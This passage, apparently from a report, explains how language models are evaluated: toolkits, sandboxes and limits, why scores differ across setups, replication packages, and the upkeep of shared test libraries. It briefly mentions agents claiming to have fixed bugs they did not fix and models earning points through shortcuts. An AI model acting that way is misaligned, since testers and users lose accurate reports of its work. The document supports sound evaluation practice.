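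Testers can guard against misleading scores by counting format failures separately. When Inspect's `answer` or `pattern` rule finds nothing to extract, Inspect still marks the answer wrong but logs an invalid format as the reason. A tester who sees 40 such entries among 200 answers knows to check the rule before publishing the score. EleutherAI similarly recommends first reading a few replies from a ten-question trial run.

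Another language model can also grade the replies, and it would handle all of those above correctly. But it makes other mistakes, may favor models from its own family, and can go out of date.

### What agent tasks add

In an agent task, the model works through many steps to do something such as find a security flaw in a program or fix a bug. The toolkit gives the model tools, such as a command line. The model writes a command, the toolkit runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a set limit.

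Commands that a model wrote could delete files or contact other computers, so toolkits run them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that often gets a fresh copy of the necessary files for each task. Another reason to use a sandbox, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, is that some tests need a whole environment of their own. A cybersecurity test, for example, might need several computers on a private network.

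Agents can also get stuck, so testers set limits. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes limits on time, tokens, messages, turns (calls to the model) and cost, with example values such as 15 minutes or $2 per task. A task that reaches a limit is still scored, nearly always as incorrect. The limits are therefore part of the elicitation, and which quantity testers limit can matter as much as the value they set.

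A description of a token limit is incomplete unless it specifies which tokens count. With each new call, the toolkit normally sends the model the whole conversation so far. If every turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model processes about 2,000 on the first turn, 4,000 on the second and 6,000 on the third, for a total of about 1,000 × n × (n + 1) after n turns. If a 500,000-token limit counts all of these, the agent reaches it during turn 22. If the limit counts only the tokens the model writes, and the model writes 500 per turn, the agent can run for 1,000 turns.

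Time limits have a similar weakness. A model that spends five of its 15 minutes waiting for busy servers has only ten left to work, so it could score lower. Inspect offers a separate "working limit" that doesn't count most of this waiting time.

An agent can report that it fixed a bug when it didn't, so a good scorer checks the result, for instance by running the program's tests. But the sandbox may fail during that check. Inspect can now record whether a timeout came from the model's program or from the sandbox, so that a scorer can exclude sandbox failures. UK AISI notes that scorers for coding tests previously counted every timeout as the model's mistake.

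*A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea more broadly in its toolkit, AuditKIT. If the log lacks the evidence a metric needs, AuditKIT leaves the item unscored instead of giving it a zero. This avoids lowering the model's score because of gaps in the log, but a score based on only part of the tasks can also mislead, so readers need the number of unscored items too.

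### The main toolkits and what each is for

EleutherAI's lm-eval addresses the problem of researchers implementing the same benchmarks in slightly different ways and then comparing the results. It is designed to run any benchmark on any model, with a documented default for each task, and does not rank benchmarks by importance. Researchers now commonly describe a test setup by naming the lm-eval version and task. Version 0.4.12, from May 2026, includes more than 60 academic benchmarks. lm-eval works best with open-weight models, where testers can use both scoring methods.

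Stanford's HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) had the broader goal of comparing many models on the same tasks and measuring more than accuracy. According to *HELM Benchmark*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, the original evaluation covered 30 models and 42 scenarios, with metrics that included bias, toxicity and efficiency. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published the results on leaderboards, along with every request and response.

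HELM was meant to stay up to date indefinitely, but it entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* rules out new features and new leaderboard evaluations, so as of December 2026 the leaderboards are mostly a historical record. Volunteers still fix significant bugs and accept well-known models and tests into the code. The core software will probably keep working for a long time, but its connections to outside APIs may not.

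UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024. The institute tests the most capable models for the British government, often as agents with tools, and Inspect puts more emphasis on sandboxes, limits and scaffolds than lm-eval does. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect. It also describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behavior, replaced its own framework with Inspect after a three-month trial. The evaluation organization METR built its testing platform on Inspect.

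Inspect had 11 releases between October 6 and October 31, 2026. Frequent releases keep it compatible with new models, but two groups that used Inspect in the same month may have run different code. Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests, is maintained separately.

In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published OLMES, a standard that fixes details such as prompt format so that scores in different papers are comparable. In June 2026, Ai2 released olmo-eval, which builds on OLMES and is for people who are still training a model. *olmo-eval* (2026) explains that these developers test a model again after every change to its data or design, and want to know whether a small difference in scores is real.

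olmo-eval reports a standard error and the smallest difference it can reliably detect, and it compares two versions of a model question by question. Suppose one version gets 140 of 200 questions right and the next gets 152. The average scores would be the same whether the newer version corrected 13 answers and made 1 new mistake, or corrected 40 and made 28 new mistakes. In the first case, the newer version is very likely better, but in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance.

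olmo-eval also runs simple question-and-answer tests without a sandbox, which is faster and cheaper, and uses containers (a common kind of sandbox) only where a test needs them. Harbor, another open framework, runs everything in containers and focuses on publishing agent benchmarks. Google's Android Bench moved to Harbor in July 2026, according to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026). The boundaries between toolkits are fairly porous. An extension lets Inspect run tests from Harbor, and AuditKIT can call lm-eval and import its results.

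### Why the same benchmark gives different scores

Two toolkits can use the same questions and the same model and still report different scores. Biderman and colleagues measured the effect of prompt format on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. In the "cloze" format, the model sees only the question, and the toolkit compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. In the "MMLU-style" format, the prompt lists the options and the toolkit compares the letters. The models are old, but the effect is very clear:

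| Model | Cloze format | MMLU-style format |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Mistral-7B leads GPT-NeoX by 12 points in one format and by 46 in the other, and each score has a margin of error of two to three points. Someone who took the two models' scores from different papers could get very different gaps, depending on which format each paper used.

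In the MMLU-style format, GPT-NeoX scores close to the 25% expected from guessing, because of the format rather than a lack of knowledge. On the easier ARC questions, it gets 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% in the MMLU-style format. When Biderman and colleagues looked at its output, they found that it wasn't following the answer format.

Even the same toolkit can give different scores after an update. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Versions of lm-eval before 0.4.0 listed MMLU's options with letters but compared the probabilities of the full answer texts. Mistral-7B scores 48.3% that way and 58.6% when the toolkit compares the probabilities of the letters.

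The method of averaging matters too. MMLU's official script averages over all questions, while some people average the 57 subject scores. Suppose a test has two subjects, one with 900 questions and one with 100. A model that gets 90% right in the first and 50% in the second scores 86% by the first method and 70% by the second. On the real MMLU, the choice changes the result by several points.

Many tests also put a few solved examples in the prompt. These show the model what kind of answer to give, so a model that would otherwise write a paragraph may answer with a single letter. Toolkits differ in how many examples they include. The leaderboard of Arabic-language tests in *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) used none, partly to make the tasks harder. Biderman and colleagues cite research in which choosing different examples changed scores significantly, so the number of examples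 doesn't fully describe the setup.

Arora and colleagues provide a more recent case for answer extraction. They asked three open models to label 100 short texts as positive or negative. First they compared each whole reply with the correct label, after some light cleanup. Then they added a rule that picks the label out of the reply:

| Model | Whole reply compared | Label extracted first |
|---|---|---|
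| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 2 13B | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 90% | 96% |

The models' answers were the same both times, but Qwen replaced Llama 3.1 in first place. That change doesn't mean much, because a three-point gap on 100 items is within the noise under either rule. The 33-point jump for Llama 2 is far more important. Llama 2 looks much worse than the other two models without extraction, but the differences that remain with extraction are no longer statistically significant.

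The software that runs the model can also affect the score. EleutherAI warns that vLLM, a popular program for serving open models quickly, occasionally produces different output from the slower Hugging Face library, which is the reference for lm-eval. Arora and colleagues asked nine models from the company Cohere one factual question in five languages, using up to four serving routes. One route left a control marker in a reply, which made a strict comparison fail, while another removed it. One model got three of the five right through one route and all five through another. This shows that the serving route can change a score, though five questions are far too few to estimate by how much.

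Some differences come from bugs. The first version of HELM Arabic left out the background text that some questions depended on. In lm-eval, a cleanup rule for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, deleted brackets and whatever was inside them, which corrupted some mathematical answers. A bug in a shared toolkit can affect many papers, but many more people are looking for it than for a bug in one group's private script.

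### When the defaults suit older models

Using one toolkit for every model removes most of these differences, but a shared setup can still lower some models' scores, as MathArena's limit on tool calls did. In the ARC table, the cloze format goes back to 2020 and suits GPT-NeoX, the oldest model in the table. A toolkit that applied this format to every model would have been consistent, but would have understated Mistral-7B's score by 22 points and Mixtral's by 25.

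The same can now happen with reasoning models. For HELM Arabic, Mai and colleagues switched off thinking wherever they could and excluded models that can't work without it. This treats the remaining models alike, but it leaves out some models and tests others without one of their main strengths. It is unclear how much this lowers the scores, since the leaderboard has no runs with thinking on for comparison. The effect may be small on school-exam questions, but the DeepSeek results showed that reasoning effort can more than double a score on hard mathematics.

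Some outdated defaults are harder to spot. Many older task files contain stop sequences, strings such as "Question:" that make the software cut off the reply. These were useful because older models often answered a question and then invented the next one. But a reasoning model might write the same string while thinking and be cut off before it reached an answer. Sutawika and colleagues record that lm-eval did not stop passing these sequences to reasoning models on vLLM until version 0.4.12.

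When EleutherAI chooses a default procedure for a benchmark, it gives first priority to whatever the people who train models agree on, ahead of the benchmark's official code. Biderman and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that developers are usually the first to learn how to get the best out of a new kind of model. That is a good reason, but the policy also gives companies influence over how others test their products. People can also tailor their models to shared defaults. Biderman and colleagues describe some who trained their models to fit the answer format of a popular leaderboard that ran on lm-eval, which raised their scores without making the models more capable.

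Updating a default has a drawback too, because new scores can't be compared with old ones, even if the update fixes a mistake. When an October 2026 update to Inspect corrected the order of text and images in some prompts, UK AISI warned that baselines "may shift on rerun".

A tester who suspects that a default setting is holding back a new model can run the old and new models with both the default and an alternative. Suppose Heron 2 scores 80% with the default and 81% with thinking on, while Heron 3 scores 81% and 93%. Heron 3 is 12 points better with thinking on, but testing only with the default would show a 1-point improvement.

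## Releasing evaluation code with a study and keeping it working

A toolkit such as lm-eval or Inspect supplies the parts that most tests share. Outsiders can't repeat a particular study on a newer model unless its authors also release its questions, prompts and grading rules. A replication package is a release that lets a stranger rerun a study without contacting its authors.

### What goes into a replication package

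Suppose the chemistry group decides to release everything behind its score of 140 out of 200. The package needs six parts:

| Part | In the chemistry test | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Code with pinned libraries | the script, plus a list of the exact version of every library | the script crashes, or runs and scores differently |
| Prompts and settings | the full text sent to Heron 2, the 8,000-token limit, medium reasoning effort | readers have to guess, and a wrong guess can change the score a lot |
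| Data | the 200 questions, or instructions for getting them | nobody can rerun the test |
| Grader | the answer key and the rule for finding the answer in a reply | a new score may reflect a new grader |
| Raw outputs | every full reply from Heron 2, with its mark | nobody can trace an odd score to particular questions |
| Baseline scores | 140 for Heron 2, and a score for one open-weight model | nobody can tell a working setup from a broken one |

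Pinning a library means recording its exact version rather than allowing later ones. If a language model does the grading, the package also needs to include the grader's dated name and instructions, because providers retire graders too. The open-weight model is included because the developer will eventually retire Heron 2, and a baseline is most useful while people can still run the model that produced it.

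A student who wants to test Heron 3 can use the package in this order:

1. Regrade Heron 2's saved replies. This requires no calls to the model and should give exactly 140. Any other number means that the grader or a library has changed.
2. Run Heron 2 again, or the open-weight model if Heron 2 is gone. The score should be close to the published one.
3. Run Heron 3.

If she skips to step 3 and gets 58%, she won't know whether Heron 3 is bad at chemistry or the software cut off its answers.

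How close the score in step 2 should be depends on how consistently the model answers. At 70%, the variance of a single right-or-wrong mark is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21. Suppose 0.06 of that comes from Heron 2 answering the same question differently each time, and the other 0.15 from some questions being harder than others. Both runs use the same questions, so only the 0.06 matters here:

SE of the difference between two runs = √(2 × 0.06 / 200) ≈ 2.4 points

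Two runs of the same setup could therefore differ by almost 5 points. A second score of 67% would be within that range, but 60% would mean something in the setup had changed.

Setting a model's randomness to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to label papers for their audit of outdated models in research. They ran the labeling system twice with the same prompt and the randomness set to zero, and the two runs disagreed about how broadly 17 of the 151 papers framed their conclusions. Rerunning such a system won't reliably recover the labels behind a published result, so researchers have to save them.

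### Checklists for describing a study

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test language models. It covers only describing a setup, which takes less work than releasing it. The items are about the model's identity, how it compares with other models, its configuration, and how well the conclusions match the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three items, which they call the Core 3:

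- the exact model version
- the "capability frame", meaning whether the paper claims to describe the best AI available, AI as people commonly use it, or one tier of models
- whether reasoning was on, if the model has a reasoning mode

They estimate this would take about two sentences. The chemistry group could write: "We tested heron-2-2026-03-10 with reasoning on, at medium effort. Our conclusions apply to mid-priced models, not to the best ones available."

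Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't reconciled the proposal's rule with the one in a separate specification for VERSIO-AI, under which journals would reject papers for not reporting a different pair of items, the model version and the date of testing. There is a good case for including the date in the core, since they had to guess when the testing was done for most of the papers in their audit because the dates were missing.

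Most papers today disclose too little to meet even a modest checklist. Of 3,052 papers whose full text could be checked, only 36 (1.2%) disclosed every configuration setting that applied. The share rose from 0.6% of papers from 2023 to 3.0% of those from 2026.

But a paper could satisfy all 13 items and still be impossible to rerun. None of the item titles mentions code, data or raw outputs, and a paper can name its "prompting strategy" without giving the prompt. The audit's own plan and lookup software are public, while its data bundle is available from Gringras and Salahshoor on request. Sharing data on request is better than nothing, but access to a replication package shouldn't depend on researchers replying.

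AI Evaluation Consensus has produced broader guidance through a public consultation and the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions and can revise their answers after seeing those of others. David Manheim is the group's head of methodology, according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), an issue of the AI Evaluation Digest's monthly newsletter, reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Organizations and individuals around the world signed a public statement in support, though this doesn't show that they have changed their habits. The guidance's coverage of maintenance is useful because a checklist that authors complete at publication can't cover what happens to the code afterward.

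*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarizes the 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The guide covers how to develop, version and document evaluation code, and how to record the model, settings, prompts and scoring methods. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* lists replication by other evaluators, "where feasible", as one purpose of disclosure. That qualification applies in many cases, including when a model has been retired, data is confidential or questions are dangerous to publish.

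Software could eventually check some of this. The AI Evaluation Digest describes "Croissant tasks", a machine-readable format that specifies a test independently of any program that runs it. Its creators demonstrated it on MMLU and then on evaluations from five conference papers.

### A health study and a newer model

In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study of health AI that drew criticism for testing old models. According to secondhand accounts, an outsider then reran the released code, following roughly the order above. They first checked it on the old models and then ran GPT-5.5 Pro, using only the public part of the data. GPT-5.5 Pro reportedly scored 79 out of 100, compared with 69 for the best earlier model. These figures are provisional because they don't come from the study or from the rerun's own records.

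If those are marks on 100 separate questions and the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 6.2 points. A 10-point gap is then only 1.6 standard errors, which isn't enough to rule out chance. Comparing the two models' replies question by question could settle whether the gap is due to chance.

If the outsider uses only the public data, part of GPT-5.5 Pro's gain could also come from having memorized the questions. It is the newer model, so its developer had more time to collect them along with other training data. The gap might be smaller on the private questions, but the outsider couldn't run those. These uncertainties wouldn't make the original study wrong about the models it tested.

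### Publishing the questions or withholding them

Researchers who publish their questions let others rerun the test and check it for mistakes. But people most want to rerun a test on models released after publication, and those models may have been trained on the questions.

The AI Evaluation Digest argues for publishing as much detail as possible about each question and answer, partly because old records can turn out to have new uses. For example, OpenAI has shown that testers can often replace a simulated environment with saved conversations and have a model write only the next turn. Even a messy public collection of chats predicted a model's behavior well, and using it cost much less than running a full simulation.

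The same issue also covers a paper that argues for withholding test questions. The paper models test design as a game between testers and developers. If developers know the questions, the easiest way to raise a score is to prepare for them, but if testers draw the questions at random from a hidden pool, developers have to improve across the whole subject. This is a mathematical argument about incentives, and it doesn't establish how much difference withholding makes in practice.

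Some test questions are also dangerous to publish. UK AISI describes a tension between being open about methods and limiting the replication of "concerning capabilities". A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen might also help that person. UK AISI considers this less of a problem for ordinary public benchmarks, and leaves open what evaluators should share.

Keeping a test private also causes problems. When the MathArena team checked the last 24 candidates for its Apex set, half were faulty. If a private test has that many faults, only its owners can find them. Researchers also have no standard method for restricting access, which makes it difficult to get results on private sets through a shared library of tests.

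Several approaches fall between full release and full secrecy:

| Approach | What outsiders can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish some questions and hold out the rest | rerun the public part | the owner has to keep running the private part |
| Delay the release | rerun everything after the delay | nobody can check the result in the meantime |
| Release code without data | inspect the method and use it on their own questions | they can't reproduce the score |
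| Publish with a marker string | rerun everything immediately | it relies on developers to filter their training data |
| Give the test to an independent tester | see results for many models | they have to trust the tester |

A held-out set can also reveal contamination. Suppose the chemistry group publishes 150 of its questions, chosen at random, and keeps 50 private. A later model scores 85% on the public part and 70% on the private part. The standard error of that gap is

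√( 0.85 × 0.15 / 150 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 50 ) ≈ 7.1 points

so the 15-point difference is just over two standard errors. With 100 questions in each part, the standard error falls to 5.8 points and the same gap is much more convincing. The group would have fewer questions to publish, though, and a boost of 7 points from memorized answers could go unnoticed with either split.

Delayed release suits tests that regularly get new versions. A group could publish version 1 once version 2 is ready, so that outsiders can check the old results while the current questions stay private. This works less well for a test that took experts a year to write, because the group may have no replacement ready.

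If the group releases only its code, it can include a few sample questions so that others can at least see the format and confirm that the script runs. A hospital could then try the method on its own records without sharing them, but this would be a new study and wouldn't check the original results.

A marker string is a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else on the internet. Whoever releases a test puts the string in every file, and model developers who want to keep the test out of their training data search for the string and delete any document that contains it. This takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers' cooperation and fails if someone posts the questions on a forum without the string. A model that can correctly complete the string from its first half has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, though a model that can't may still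 have trained on the questions.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes the last approach in the table. AI companies would give their internal tests to independent testers, who would run them on models from many companies and publish the scores but not the questions. Candidates include Anthropic's tests of agentic misalignment and the private part of OpenAI's GDPval. Private tests could then be run on more models, but outsiders still couldn't check them for faulty questions.

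Whether to publish all the questions or hold some out can reasonably depend on how hard they would be to replace. A group whose program can quickly generate a thousand new arithmetic problems loses little by publishing the old ones. The case for holding some out is much stronger if experts wrote the questions by hand.

### Inspect Evals and the work of keeping tests running

Even good code can stop working after it is published. The best-documented attempt to keep many tests working at once is Inspect Evals, a library of evaluations for UK AISI's Inspect toolkit. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that before the library existed, organizations often wrote separate versions of the same benchmark, which duplicated work and meant that few people reviewed each version. UK AISI created the library with the nonprofit Arcadia Impact and Canada's Vector Institute, and launched it in November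 2024.

A user can run each test in the Inspect Evals library with one command, including *VQA-RAD*, a set of questions about medical scans.

The library had more than 70 evaluations after eight months and more than 90 by September 2025. Much of the early growth came from volunteers. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week programs in which one project manager supervised five to ten volunteer engineers. Each volunteer wrote a plan covering the test's scope, scoring and checks, then converted the test for Inspect. The volunteers worked in pairs to check each other's code on part of the data.

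The maintainers also read logs to check that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks. This can reveal a broken tool that lowers every model's score, or a shortcut that lets a model earn points without completing the task.

The last check is to reproduce a published score to within 5%. Abbas and colleagues report that larger differences are fairly common because authors often leave out details such as the randomness setting or the exact service they used. Some of the original code also has bugs, in which case a correct new version should not match the published score, and someone has to work out which of the two is right.

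Cost weakens this check. Contributors are supposed to run the whole test when they can, but they often run only a random sample, limited to $100 or to 10–20% of the questions. For the chemistry test, 10% is 20 questions. If the tolerance is 5 points either way, the model must answer 13, 14 or 15 of them correctly to match the published 70%. A correct copy of the test would fail by chance more than 40% of the time.

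With the original study's raw outputs, the volunteer could compare the new and old answers to the same 20 questions, so the result wouldn't depend on whether the sample happened to be easy or hard. The model's own inconsistency would still affect the comparison, but it can be small, as LiveNerf's screening of Claude Opus 5.5 showed.

Abbas and colleagues also have a method, based on a formula from Miller, for deciding how many times to repeat each question. They run 100 questions ten times each, then measure how much answers to the same question vary and how much average scores vary between questions. More repeats are worthwhile only until the first measure, divided by the number of repeats, is much smaller than the second.

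In the Heron 2 example, those quantities are 0.06 and 0.15. Asking every question five times reduces the first to 0.012 and lowers the standard error of the score from 3.2 to 2.8 points. Even unlimited repeats couldn't get the standard error below 2.7, so the group would do better to spend any remaining money on new questions.

The library runs models without special prompts or scaffolds, to keep comparisons consistent. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this can favor models that happen to work well with a plain prompt.

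### Who pays for maintenance

By late 2025, the library had more users than its staff could support. Arcadia Impact, which managed it under a contract with UK AISI, applied for $50,000 to cover September to November. It had asked UK AISI to raise its capacity from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3.0, but tight budgets and a new tax requirement cut it to 1.2.

Arcadia Impact aimed to respond to proposed code changes and bug reports within three days. It calculated that meeting this target more than 80% of the time would require at least 68 hours of engineering, but expected to have fewer than 45. It warned that reviews and bug fixes could almost stop without more money.

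Users reported more serious problems than slow replies: crashes, badly configured tools and models that found shortcuts without anyone noticing. Staff at UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used the library for important work such as testing models before release. Some didn't trust its versions of the tests and did their own quality checks, the kind of duplicated work the library was supposed to end. Arcadia Impact attributed much of the trouble to the original researchers, who have little incentive to check quality carefully and didn't write their tests for such uses.

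With the grant, the three-month budget would be £90,000, or about £1,000 for each of the 90 evaluations. That is about £4,000 per evaluation a year. This is a rough estimate, since the money also paid for new features and management, and a test that needs several sandboxes takes far more work than a multiple-choice quiz. But it shows why a research group with a three-year grant is unlikely to maintain its own test for a decade.

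Arcadia Impact got the full $50,000 from several grantmakers, but this was a short-term solution. One grantmaker, Marius Hobbhahn, contributed $10,000 and argued that a large funder should provide hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. Applicants for funding naturally emphasize the problems that money can fix. Still, Arcadia Impact's complaints about quality are more believable because they also reflect badly on its own library.

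As of release 0.30.0 in November 2026, the library has a new maintainer, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026) sets out a stricter policy, under which only pre-approved contributors can submit code changes. Others can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

In 2024, Allaire invited contributions from the whole field, and more than a dozen users had already supplied tests. The policy has since changed, probably because reviews take time, and Arcadia Impact had already identified them as a growing burden. The new one should keep quality more even, but someone who finds a bug and knows how to fix it now has to wait for a maintainer to do it.

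Researchers can still add a test to a register, which links to code they keep elsewhere. This lets the collection grow without adding as much to the maintainers' work, but it leaves each test's author responsible for upkeep, so a listed test may stop working when its author changes jobs.

### How code breaks when nobody changes it

An evaluation script relies on libraries, which rely on other libraries, and all of them rely on a version of the programming language. The script may also download its questions from one website and send them to a model on another. A change in any of these can break the script or alter its results. When Hugging Face released version 4.0.0 of the software that many evaluations use to load their questions, some evaluations in the evaluation library stopped working entirely. Arcadia Impact warned that others can start to behave differently without anyone noticing.

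Tests in a collection can also have incompatible requirements. If one test requires version 3 of a library and another requires version 4, no single installation can run both. In release 0.30.0, the science test SciKnowEval depends on a library that the package installs only for Python 3.12 and older, so users of Python 3.13 or 3.14 can run every evaluation except that one. Generality Labs recommends Python 3.11 or 3.12, which solves the problem until something else requires a newer version.

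Pinning every library to an exact version prevents most surprises, but Inspect Evals pins very few. For instance, it accepts version 4.8.5 or later of the library that loads datasets, so two people who install the same release six months apart may end up with different software. This is sensible for a shared library, because strict pins would stop it from receiving fixes and would often clash with a user's other programs. But researchers who use Inspect Evals in a paper want their code to keep working as it did when they published, so they should save a full list of the versions they had installed.

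They can go further and save a container with all the software inside it. That protects the old result well, but it can make a new model harder to test. Code from March 2026 may not support a reasoning setting that a provider introduced in October, so the student who wants to test Heron 3 may have to update at least the model adapter. If she updates only the adapter, then regrades Heron 2's saved replies and gets the same scores, she can be fairly confident that the grading hasn't changed.

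### Bug fixes and version numbers

Repairs can also change scores. Suppose four answers in the chemistry key are wrong, and Heron 2 gave the right answer to three of those questions and the key's wrong answer to none. Correcting the key raises its score from 140 to 143, so papers from before the fix report 70% and later ones report 71.5% for the same replies.

A version number on the task prevents this confusion, provided the maintainers raise it whenever a change could affect scores. What happens to the old results depends on the kind of change:

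| Change to the test | Version | How to update an old score |
|---|---|---|
| Faster download of the questions | stays at 1.0 | nothing to do |
| Corrected answer key | becomes 1.1 | regrade the saved replies |
| Corrected mistake in the prompt | becomes 2.0 | run the model again |

Regrading the model's existing answers fixes an error in the answer key, because the model never saw the key. If the prompt was wrong, the model has to be rerun on the corrected prompt, which nobody can do once the developer retires the model. The old score then stays on version 1.1 permanently.

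The record should also include the toolkit's version, since updates such as Inspect's October 2026 fix to some prompts can change scores even when the task file stays the same.

Version numbers help only with changes that people know about. To catch other changes, maintainers can save a few hundred model replies with their correct marks and regrade them automatically after every update. This requires no calls to a model, and in the earlier chemistry example it would have caught the switch to more lenient number matching the same day.

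Checking the rest of the program costs more. Abbas and colleagues repeat their manual tests whenever someone updates an evaluation. They describe this testing as a substantial burden and want to automate it. If each of 90 tests used its full $100 allowance, rechecking the library on one model would cost $9,000. A maintainer with a small budget might reasonably postpone a minor fix, so known bugs may remain.

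### Whether anyone reruns released code

Releasing and maintaining evaluation code would be hard to justify if nobody used it. Many researchers suspect that most released code goes unused, and they may be right. In Iacono's audit, only three of 40 papers clearly repeated any of their own tests on a successor model. That figure doesn't include reruns by outsiders, which are harder to count because people who reproduce the original result have little reason to publish it.

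There is better evidence that people use shared, maintained code. Arcadia Impact lists UK AISI, CAISI, METR and the research organization RAND among the users of Inspect Evals. One UK AISI researcher said that CAISI had based its version of Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on the Inspect Evals version. Arcadia Impact collected these statements for a funding application, so they come from satisfied users, but the Cybench example is a specific case of a government body building on code others had released.

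A typical study's code may not get as much use as the code in Inspect Evals, whose maintainers choose well-known tests that still separate the best models. A one-off script for a paper on, say, legal advice in Portuguese may never have a second user.

The objection is therefore a good argument against maintaining all evaluation code, but a weaker one against releasing it. Toolkits such as Inspect already log every prompt and reply, so a group that uses one can publish its raw outputs with little extra work. Those outputs are useful even if nobody runs the code, because critics can regrade them, as critics of the 2023 study of GPT-4 did. Maintenance is more expensive, so it makes sense to spend that money on tests people still use.

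AI may also make reruns much less work. The AI Evaluation Digest says that a language model can now replicate a paper by reading it, writing the code and running the experiments. It also describes ResearchClawBench, where agents given the raw data and relevant literature often got the experimental protocol wrong, although that result predates today's strongest models.

If an agent can write a missing script in an hour, the script becomes less important. The prompt, settings and data matter as much as before, because an agent would have to guess any details missing from the paper. Without raw outputs or baseline scores to compare with, nobody could tell whether it had guessed correctly.

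## Recording shared results and comparing scores across versions

A replication package covers a single study. To compare scores across studies, readers need to know how each score was produced, and most published scores don't include that information. For example, LLaMA 65B, an open model from 2023, has public scores on the MMLU knowledge test of 63.7% from HELM and 48.8% from lm-eval.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue for a common format for recording results. The format, also called Every Eval Ever, comes with a public database of results. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched both in February 2026. By May the database had about 230,000 results, which contributors had converted from 31 other formats.

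### What a record contains

A record is a text file about one run of one model. The chemistry group's record for Heron 2 might look like this:

| Part of the record | What it covers | Heron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | who ran the test, their relationship to the developer, and whether the contributor ran it or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard | the university group, independent, own run |
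| Software | the toolkit and its version | the group's script, version 1.0 |
| Model | the developer, the model name and the access route | heron-2-2026-03-10, through the developer's API |
| Settings | randomness, token limit, stop sequences, tools and so on | default randomness, 8,000 tokens, medium reasoning effort |
| Result | the metric, its range, whether higher is better, the score and its uncertainty | accuracy, 0 to 1, higher is better, 0.70 ± 0.032 |
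| Dates | when the test ran, and when the contributor created the record | March 14 and March 20, 2026 |
| Individual answers (optional) | each question, reply, extracted answer and mark | a separate file with 200 rows |

The access route has two possible fields, one for a company's API and one for software on the tester's own computer. The direction of the metric (whether higher or lower is better) matters because a score of 0.31 can be good on a test for toxic language and poor on a coding test.

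Few of these fields are required. If a contributor doesn't know the token limit, it is recorded as missing rather than given a default value. This lets the database include old results that a stricter standard would exclude, but a valid record can be nearly empty. The date of the record is required but the date of the test is optional, so a score from a 2023 paper added in 2026 may have only a 2026 date.

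Every run gets its own random identifier, so the database can keep both LLaMA scores. Nobody edits a record once the maintainers accept it. To correct an error, a contributor adds a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. Anyone who repeats an analysis a year later can still find the data it used.

### Converting toolkit logs

Filling in records by hand would be tedious, so the project includes converters for the logs of HELM, lm-eval and Inspect.

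An Inspect log has nearly everything in one file. The converter also reads the model name returned with the answers, so if a tester requested "gpt-4o-mini", a floating name, the record can list the snapshot that replied, such as gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. If a language model graded the answers, the converter can save the grader's name and instructions too.

HELM spreads the same information over several files. Its converter combines them and uses the date of the earliest request to the model as the test date.

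lm-eval stores results for many tasks together, and the converter makes one record for each. It can include individual answers only if the tester saved them. One of its defaults is questionable: when a saved answer has no numerical mark, the converter gives it a zero and labels it incorrect. A gap in the log then looks like a mistake by the model, a problem that AuditKIT avoids.

But about 71% of the results in the database came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, rather than from toolkit logs. Papers usually give far less detail than logs.

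### What the records are missing

The access route is missing or unknown in 98% of the results, partly because a few huge sources leave it out. When Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats equal weight, 27% of results included the route, and 23% included the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) or the token limit.

Model names are also inconsistent. The 25 most common models in the database include both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 results, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. So the reported total of 22,235 models is probably too high, and a search for one spelling would miss about half of that model's results.

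Batzner and colleagues also reran three older open models on 14 HELM tests and compared the new marks with HELM's published ones, question by question. They matched questions using a fingerprint calculated from the prompt and the correct answer. Three kinds of disagreement stood out:

- On a product-matching test, both sets had 1,000 examples with the same numbering, but not one example in common. A data library had changed the order of its rows, so the same random selection picked different products. Matching by number would have compared marks on unrelated questions.
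- On a reasoning test, one model's published replies were all empty and scored zero. The model had started each reply with a line break, which the software treated as a signal to stop.
- On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed for all three models.

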